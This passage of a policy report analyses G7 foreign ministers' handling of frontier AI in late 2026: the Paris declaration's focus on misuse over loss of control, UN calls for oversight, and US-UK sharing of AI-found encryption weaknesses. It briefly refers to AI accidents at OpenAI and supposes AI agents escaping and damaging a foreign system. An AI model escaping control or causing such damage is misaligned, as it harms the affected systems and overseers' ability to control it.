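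Later in 2025 the ICC decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source product, amid worries that sanctions could interrupt American services. The June 2026 shutdown gave European buyers of AI reason to worry about interruptions too.

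## 9 to 11 November 2026: the ministers' responses and the joint declaration

The foreign ministers discussed AI in private and on 10 November adopted a joint declaration with a short passage on frontier models. According to 日本時事新聞's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the English text, they recognised the models' scientific and economic opportunities, warned that hostile states and other malicious actors could misuse them, and agreed to keep discussing the subject. None of Rubio's counterparts is known to have answered his post in public.

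### The AI session

The single meeting on AI had taken place by 4:20 p.m. on 10 November, when Haberler reported Barrot's comments on it. No known account records when it started, who attended or what anyone presented.

It is also unclear whether the foreign ministers France had invited as guests took part. If France limited the talks on AI security to close partners, as it had in October, the guests missed the session. A smaller group could have discussed accidents and intelligence more easily, but would have heard nothing from countries that mostly use models developed elsewhere.

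In the summary of its opening-day briefing, the German Federal Foreign Office referred to "the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence", which left room for Rubio's interest in innovation. Further down, it announced a discussion of AI's effects on peace and security, the subject France wanted to raise.

There is no sign that any of the company heads who took part in Macron's meeting at the Élysée also addressed the foreign ministers.

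### What the other ministers said

Barrot made the only known proposal, calling for a new form of coordination that included foreign ministers. As reported, the proposal concerned which officials should deal with one another and was not an answer to Rubio, who had written about putting innovation first. A government could want both the new coordination and an innovation-first policy.

Jiji Press' *G7 Foreign Ministers Adopt Statement Addressing Ukraine* (2026) reports that Motegi, the Japanese minister, said at his own press conference that the G7 had confirmed its cooperation on emerging technology and economic security. "Emerging technology" normally includes AI, but his example was the theft of crypto assets, which North Korea is believed to use to pay for its nuclear and missile programmes. The ministers had apparently discussed North Korean hacking on the first day, since *G7 Foreign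 Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks* (2026) appeared shortly after 1 a.m. in Paris on 10 November. Japan therefore publicly emphasised theft by a particular hostile state. Motegi's reported remarks do not take a side between innovation and regulation.

After Macron's meeting at the Élysée, Britain wanted to take international standards for AI to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), a Lebanese news report from the evening of 9 November. Miliband had promised much the same at the Security Council in September. The British aim is hard to reconcile with the American rejection of global governance, but it predates Rubio's post, and the report connects it with Macron's meeting. Miliband is not known to have commented on AI at the foreign ministers' meeting.

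Wadephul did not mention AI in the statement his ministry published before he left for Paris. He listed four recent international meetings, in Istanbul, Atlanta, Warsaw and now Paris, as proof that diplomacy was "in full swing", and said Germany used its place in such groups to protect European interests. His officials provided the description of the AI discussion.

Tajani of Italy, Anand of Canada and Kaja Kallas, the EU's High Representative, made no known public statement on AI in Paris. LaPresse's *G7 ministri Esteri a Parigi, Tajani accolto da Barrot* (2026), an Italian report on Tajani's arrival, put the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran at the centre of the talks. All three may have spoken about AI behind closed doors. Even if they did not, their public silence would be weak evidence of indifference, because journalists were asking about other subjects. According to Jiji Press, attention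 during the meeting focused on whether American foreign policy would change after the midterm elections. Rubio replied that the president had always been the main factor in setting that policy and would remain so.

That answer applies to AI as well. An ally who wanted a different American AI policy had to persuade Trump, and arguing with Rubio's post on social media would not have helped. The ministers were also negotiating a common text with Rubio, which gave them a reason to object in private. That text is the best available evidence of what Canada, Italy and the EU were willing to support in Paris.

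### How the joint declaration came about

Journalists had arrived expecting no joint communiqué because French officials had signalled there would be none. At the end of the meeting, however, Barrot announced that the ministers had adopted a 12-page statement. France had not released it by late that night, but it appeared on 11 November on the websites of the French, German and British foreign ministries.

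No French official is known to have explained the change. The ministers could hardly have written 12 pages on more than a dozen subjects between meetings, so their officials had probably been negotiating drafts well before they arrived. If so, the French signal reflected how confident France was of reaching an agreement, rather than whether a draft existed.

France had good reasons to be cautious about promising a joint text. Such a promise gives every other government leverage, since any of them can threaten to embarrass the host by refusing to sign. That threat is much weaker if nobody expects a text. France could also have issued a chair's statement instead, as it had on AI security three weeks earlier. And the French Foreign Ministry had presented the G7 in March as a place for dialogue, an aim that a meeting can achieve without producing a document.

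The published copies differ slightly. The versions from the FCDO and the French Foreign Ministry refer to negotiations on the future security "of Europe", while the German Federal Foreign Office has "in Europe". The British text urges Iran to stop "its" support for armed groups and the German one has "their". These differences look like the result of hurried editing, which might also explain the overnight delay, and do not suggest a continuing dispute.

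The agreement was more surprising because the G20 foreign ministers had achieved so little in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October. They held three sessions, on geopolitics, energy and supply chains, according to 日本時事新聞's *G20外相会合、茂木外相が3会合で発言 海峡の航行回復と過剰生産を提起* (2026). Motegi spoke at all three, calling for free and safe shipping through the blocked straits of the Middle East and for action on export restrictions and excess industrial capacity. No session was devoted to AI. Wadephul's statement shows that the Europeans saw Atlanta and Paris as part of the same series of meetings, though the two groups are very different.

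The G7 ministers in Paris agreed on criticism of China that the G20 meeting in Atlanta could not have adopted, because Russia and China belong to the G20 and would have had to consent. The ministers condemned China for supplying Russia with weapons, military training and dual-use components (parts with both civilian and military uses), and criticised increasingly assertive Chinese activity in the waters east of Taiwan. In their joint text they also took up some of what Motegi had raised in Atlanta, expressing concern about non-market practices and economic coercion in the trade in critical minerals.

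The finished declaration gave the Americans support for the "US-led efforts" to end the war in Ukraine and praise for US Central Command's work in clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz. The Europeans secured a sentence saying that negotiations on Europe's future security must include them, and France and Britain got a mention of their own multinational initiative in the strait. The ministers also recognised Britain's finding that Iran was involved in an incident on 27 September at RAF Fairford, an air base in England.

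Other sentences also match the interests of particular governments. Japan obtained a demand that North Korea immediately resolve the question of the Japanese citizens it abducted. Germany had announced a focus on the "shadow fleet", the ships Russia uses to evade sanctions, and the ministers promised to target the fleet's insurers, oil traders and intermediaries. The ministers also welcomed cyber aid to Ukraine under a scheme that Italy chaired, an alliance on critical minerals that began under Canada's presidency, and an EU pledge against tolls on shipping. Who asked for each sentence is inferred from these interests, but the pattern is typical of the G7. A long declaration can be easier to agree on than a short one because the governments have more to trade.

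The ministers also left out what they could not agree on. In the passage on Iran, they strongly condemned Iranian attacks on neighbouring countries and the obstruction of the strait, but did not mention the American strikes that came first, which the allies had not approved. They said they would constrain Iran "economically and politically" if diplomacy failed. This wording let Rubio sign a firm text without committing the others to support more bombing.

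### The passage on frontier models

日本時事新聞 lists 17 headings in the declaration, eight on countries and regions and nine on particular subjects. "Frontier models" is the sixteenth, between satellites and economic security.

The heading uses "frontier models" instead of the White House's "superintelligence" or the usual "artificial intelligence". The ministers may have chosen the term to avoid deciding between the other two. But France had already used it in the October chair's statement and in the Paris Call, so the drafters may have just kept it. 日本時事新聞 does not mention "superintelligence" in its account of the passage. "AI" still appears in the name of the Hiroshima AI Process.

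The heading also limits the subject to the strongest models, so Rubio could accept the warning without conceding anything on AI regulation in general.

The risks the ministers named were all forms of misuse. They warned that malicious actors, both states and others, could use frontier models for cyberattacks and crime, or to acquire or strengthen chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities. A small group with no weapons programme might acquire such capabilities by using a model in place of trained specialists, while a state might use one to strengthen a programme it already has. Safeguards that stop a beginner from getting basic instructions may do little against a government with its own scientists.

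The digital ministers' warning in May, in the text published by the G7 Research Group, was narrower and did not single out states. The November list added crime, nuclear weapons and explosives. These additions suited a meeting of foreign ministers, who deal with hostile governments and armed groups. They also suited the US government, which had restricted American models in June for fear of hacking.

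| | Digital ministers' declaration, May | French chair's statement, October | Foreign ministers' declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed American consent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subject | AI systems and models | Frontier models | Frontier models |
| Misuse | Cyber activities; chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | Cyberattacks and crime; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities |
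| Loss of control | Absent | Included | Absent from the published summaries |
| Benefits | A "pro-innovation approach" to the risks | Opportunities that are "inherently global" | Scientific and economic opportunities |
| Next step | Talks on comparing risk assessments | Better sharing of information about risks and incidents; perhaps a high-level group | Further discussion, in the Hiroshima process and elsewhere |

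Rubio obtained less on innovation than his post had called for. Almost any government would sign a sentence recognising that a technology offers opportunities, and such a sentence does not put innovation first. The May declaration had come closer to his position with its "pro-innovation approach", a phrase absent from both the Japanese and Turkish summaries of the November text. He may have tried to restore it and failed, but it is at least as likely that he spent little effort on the wording, given how much else was under negotiation.

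Haberler reported that the ministers also stressed the need for stronger security in the governance of AI. This wording was compatible with the American position, because Trump and Kratsios had objected only to governance by international bodies. Rubio could read it as describing Washington's own testing of models, while Barrot could read it as support for more cooperation between countries.

The ministers committed to little in practice. They agreed to continue their discussions through the Hiroshima process and other channels. That process is voluntary, so the declaration gives developers no new duties. The summaries include no deadline.

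The ministers were more specific about other technologies. To protect satellites, they encouraged cooperation in sharing information about incidents and practising recovery. They wanted to work with industry to make repair ships and spare parts for undersea cables easier to obtain. They also launched the network of ports against drug smuggling, together with Brazil and South Korea, and reaffirmed the importance of a G7 platform for coordinating responses to economic coercion.

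These examples weaken one possible American objection to Barrot's proposal, since the United States evidently accepts some G7 coordination mechanisms and is willing to tell allies when a critical system fails. An arrangement for AI accidents could work much like the one for satellites, though AI companies may have to disclose how their models work or how an intruder got in, which raises questions about trade secrets and security. Those questions could justify careful rules on what to share, but not a refusal to share anything. As far as the published summaries show, Barrot asked for new coordination on the same day the ministers adopted a text that did not include it.

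The most interesting omission is loss of control. The October chair's statement and the Paris Call, which did not need American consent, both mention the risk. The May declaration and apparently the November one, which the United States had to approve, do not. The ministers might not have thought of it in May, two months before the accidents at OpenAI, but that does not explain its absence in November, because Barrot had spent much of the autumn talking about those accidents.

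The pattern suggests American resistance but does not prove it. Foreign ministers may have found it more natural to discuss hostile actors than faulty machines, Germany and Italy had not signed the Paris Call either, and the drafters may have wanted a short passage. Still, an innovation-first government can accept a warning about misuse, which puts the blame on an enemy, much more easily than one about loss of control, which puts it on the product. The products involved in the summer's accidents were American.

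### The passage on the United Nations

Rubio had more success getting the UN into the declaration. The declaration puts "UN reform" and more efficient humanitarian aid under one heading, the first of the nine subjects that follow the regional crises.

"Reform" is a milder word than "accountability" and commits the ministers to less, since Guterres was already pursuing his own reforms. The heading alone does not show whether the other members accepted Rubio's word, "accountability". The reference to more efficient humanitarian aid recalls the conditions Washington attached to its relief pledge in December 2025. Aid was a sensible place to look for agreement because the other members also pay for it.

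Elsewhere the ministers relied heavily on the UN's authority. They called on every UN member to apply the sanctions on Iran that returned in September 2025 under a Security Council resolution. They also urged Iran to cooperate fully with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. They wanted the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, to release 70 detained UN employees, and asked for the early implementation of Resolution 2803, in which the Security Council endorsed Trump's plan for Gaza.

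The United States had therefore agreed to a text that treats Security Council decisions as binding on others, while it was withholding much of what it owed the UN. This has some logic, since Washington has a veto in the Council but not in the General Assembly. But it is awkward for a government that wants the UN to do less, because inspections and relief work need staff and money.

The declaration has no separate heading for the International Criminal Court, which Rubio had attacked the day before the meeting. The published summaries name only one forum for AI, the G7's Hiroshima process, and do not connect the UN with AI. Britain and France had both argued in September for global rules, but neither seems to have got that aim into the text. The "other channels" for discussion might include the UN, but Rubio could read the phrase differently.

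### Comparison with the Niagara statement of November 2025

The foreign ministers had also agreed on a wide-ranging statement a year earlier, at Niagara in Canada. Both texts are largely in the past tense and record what the ministers noted, condemned or called for. Diplomats use this form to report agreement on a point without necessarily promising to act on it.

Canada did not include AI among the subjects it invited other countries to Niagara to discuss. France held a session on frontier models, and the joint declaration has a heading for them, so the subject gained a firmer place in the foreign ministers' work. Between the two meetings, the models changed a good deal and the presidency passed from Canada to France. A host with other interests could have dropped the subject, and the 2027 host still can.

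Much of the Canadian agenda continued after France took over as host. The Niagara text published by commonspace.eu has a passage on "Maritime security and prosperity", and the Paris declaration covers shipping, ports and undersea cables. Canada's alliance for producing critical minerals got a longer name and a wider role under France. The ministers promised at Niagara to return to migration at a later meeting, and in Paris they gave forced displacement its own heading.

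Some of the regional subjects changed too. The Niagara ministers called for humanitarian access and a lasting peace in eastern Congo, and welcomed a conference on Africa's Great Lakes region that Paris hosted in October 2025. Congo has no heading in the 2026 declaration, although the Horn of Africa and Sudan do. A subject included one year may be left out the next, and the passage on frontier models contains no date by which the ministers must return to it.

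## 12 November to early December 2026: what each side did next

Neither the United States nor France softened its public position after the meeting. Trump rejected international regulation again on 19 November, and four days later Macron proposed making the principles of the Paris Call a condition of doing business. In early December, however, the United States and Britain confirmed that they had shared secret information about a danger AI had uncovered.

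### Trump's remarks in Shenzhen

Trump spoke on 19 November to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include China, Russia, Japan and Canada. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also said that the United States would not allow anything "to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for "super intelligence".

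News organisations quoted Trump's most important phrase differently. Bloomberg quoted him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation", and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust". In AFP's version, he opposed "globalist regulation". If he said "robust", he was rejecting strong rules of any kind, including American ones, about two weeks after saying he didn't mind guardrails, whereas "globalist" would limit his objection to rules from international bodies. AFP's version seems more likely, since he had used "globalist" at the UN in September. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes him as rejecting global rules.

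Xi Jinping, the host in Shenzhen, called for AI to remain under human control. Trump had said he could accept guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, so Xi's appeal gave him a chance to ask what limits China would accept and let others verify. Xi had not committed China to anything, but Trump could have tested his appeal without giving the UN any role.

A few days earlier, the United States had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers in several countries. A Chinese company that cannot import such chips can rent computers containing them in another country and use them over the internet. The measure restricts what businesses in those countries may sell, so Washington was willing to impose AI rules across borders when it wrote them itself.

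### Guterres's call from Bridgetown

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to an Al Jazeera story reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). A UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026) includes a weaker request he made the same day, for governments to "begin discussions" on such a framework, which they could do in 2027 and still be years from an agreement.

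The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Bengio, Altman and Amodei had asked the Security Council for much of this in September. Guterres also proposed support for countries that could not carry out the measures alone. He wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

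He said the aim was not to stop innovation or spread fear, but he also said AI models must not develop faster than people's capacity to control their safety. Taken literally, that could require a developer to wait, a requirement the United States had refused to accept from an international body.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," he said, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Two weeks earlier Rubio had demanded accountability from the UN itself. The two demands are compatible, since a government could want both a better-run UN and stricter duties for AI companies.

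Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries that had earned trust because others held them to account. The comparison supports regulation, but not necessarily by the UN. National authorities license medicines and nuclear plants. A UN agency sets international standards for aviation, but governments certify the aircraft. An American official could accept the comparison and conclude that Washington should regulate AI.

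The Council had at least returned to the subject two months after France's meeting. A new informal expert group of its members, on technology, peace and security, had first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The same report says that around 100 countries failed in Geneva the previous week to secure negotiations on a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. If governments cannot agree even to negotiate on one military use of AI, a year is very little time to agree on a general framework.

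### The replies to Guterres

Washington is not known to have replied directly to the Bridgetown proposal. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen already applied to it, because a framework with independent international oversight is close to what he calls globalist regulation. The administration preferred voluntary commitments at home. In September, Trump had hosted American technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to the Dominican Republic Post.

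France responded more favourably. Macron told the summit in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, compared with six countries and ten companies on the Canadian list of 9 November. It is unclear whether the new signatories include any more G7 members.

He also argued that companies should have to agree to the Call's principles before they get access to markets. That would bring a voluntary text much closer to regulation. Google and Meta could decline to sign without penalty in November, but they could hardly give up selling in Europe. France cannot impose such a condition by itself because the EU sets most of the rules for its single market. The Call's loose wording would also have to be made more precise before a regulator could enforce it. Washington would probably treat the condition as a trade barrier aimed at American companies.

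Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a similar proposal for small countries. She agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale. The American government had shown in June that it could shut off a model for foreign customers, and Mottley wanted the customer to have that power. Barbados is too small a market to insist on it alone, so her proposal depends on larger buyers making the same demand.

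The participants in Bridgetown treated safety and wider use of AI as compatible. They proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give poorer countries access to shared regional pools of AI chips. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster in the global South. Kratsios had also argued for faster spread there in a February speech in New Delhi, but without calling for the common safeguards that the UN wanted.

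### A shared warning about encryption

The handling of a discovery about encryption shows how Washington cooperated with an ally. Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and military communications with mathematical problems that computers would take too long to solve. If someone finds a much faster way to solve one of these problems, every system that relies on it becomes weaker. Governments were already planning to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems and should withstand future quantum computers.

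On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had reported new findings affecting the security of some of the encryption now in use. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption and told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods (The Korea Herald, 2026, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*). The two statements are consistent because adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a secret that must last for ten years needs protection now even if nobody can break the encryption today.

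Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The discovery was separate from Anthropic's theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods, published on 30 November.

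Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already begun private talks with the NSA and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the summer. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an Axios account of these talks. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but they had not done so. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic publicly confirmed that they had found weaknesses.

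Different groups therefore received different amounts of information:

| Who | What they learned |
|---|---|
| US government | The companies' findings, in private talks that began in the summer |
| Britain | Classified information about the discovery, from its American partner |
| Everyone else | That the weaknesses exist, that there is no immediate threat, and general advice on replacing older encryption |

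Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. This is normal in intelligence sharing, where the country that supplies a secret usually decides who else may hear it. Britain presumably received enough detail to judge that the discovery was valid, but was not free to pass the information on.

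This was security cooperation between Britain and the United States, without the UN. They acted through agencies that have exchanged secrets for decades, and neither needed a new treaty or a vote. They had good reason to limit who was involved, because a full description of the weakness would help an attacker as much as a defender, and American intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work. A UN body that reported such details to all its members would have to share them with Russia and China.

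The disadvantage is that other countries use the same encryption. They could follow the NSA's public advice, but they could not judge for themselves which systems were in most danger. It is not publicly known whether Washington also briefed France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Canada. Of these, only Canada belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, alongside the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. France could fairly cite this as a reason for the wider G7 coordination Barrot had requested.

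Sharing the information did not produce a common policy either. The NSA wanted the most sensitive networks to move faster, while the NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should convert their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse stressed that these deadlines were not optional, and said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

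### Whether American practice matched the words

Briefing Britain was largely consistent with what US officials had already said about international cooperation. Helberg had said in June that he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, and Kratsios had accepted dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance. The briefing also fits the joint declaration's warning about misuse of frontier models in cyberattacks.

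The administration's actions fit less well with the innovation-first part of the position, which opposes anything that would "control and stifle" AI. According to Constantin, the administration was alarmed by the companies' results on breaking encryption and asked them to pause that work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA also reviewed unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. The administration had rejected or pulled back several models. Jim VandeHei of Axios compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. This is one journalist's account of private dealings, but it agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic had experienced in June.

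The case is weak evidence of what Washington would do after an accident like the one in July. A weakness in encryption threatens both American and British secrets, so both governments gained from the briefing. If an American company's agents escaped and damaged a system in France, the company could face lawsuits and embarrassment, and Washington would have more reason to keep quiet. The disclosures about encryption also began with companies that chose to come forward, and Barrot had complained about that dependence on voluntary reports.

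### "Superintelligence" after Paris

American officials kept using Trump's new name for AI. In its December announcement, the NSA called companies that build frontier AI "frontier SI companies". The abbreviation makes the usage harder for foreigners to follow, since "SI" could also mean superintelligence in the technical sense.

The main American statements of these weeks added little substance to Rubio's innovation agenda. Trump's reported remarks in Shenzhen were mostly about the rules he would refuse, and the agencies' announcements concerned defence against a specific threat. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, came closer when the White House shared the companies' statement on 5 December. He said the companies' cooperation with the government was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". But he was describing a relationship between Washington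 and American companies. A G7 agenda would have to specify what the allies contribute and what they get in return, for example shared research funds or guaranteed access to American models.

### When the dispute returns

Several dates in the following year give both sides another opportunity:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 leaders' summit at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami |
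| 1 January 2027 | The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France |
| 1 January 2027 | The next UN Secretary-General takes office |
| During 2027 | Britain holds the G20 presidency |
| Late November 2027 | The year that Guterres proposed for agreeing on a framework ends |

The G20 summit is Trump's first chance to raise innovation as host of a larger group. In December 2025 Rubio announced three themes for the American presidency of the G20: removing regulatory burdens, securing energy supply chains and pioneering new technologies. Innovation-first language on AI would suit the first and third. But a detailed text on AI seems unlikely, because the G20 works by consensus and the foreign ministers had poor results in Atlanta.

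In 2027 the United States will set the G7's agenda and Britain will set the G20's. Rubio can drop France's session on frontier models or replace it with one on investment and exports. Miliband has promised to put the control of AI at the centre of the G20, which includes China. The United States can block an agreement in the G20 as easily as in the G7, but it cannot stop Britain from raising the issue with China.

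Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and on 23 November the UN had not yet chosen his successor. He said he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI properly to keep control of its world. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a candidate. A candidate who needs American support has a reason to say little about global oversight of AI before the appointment, but would be freer to discuss it afterwards.
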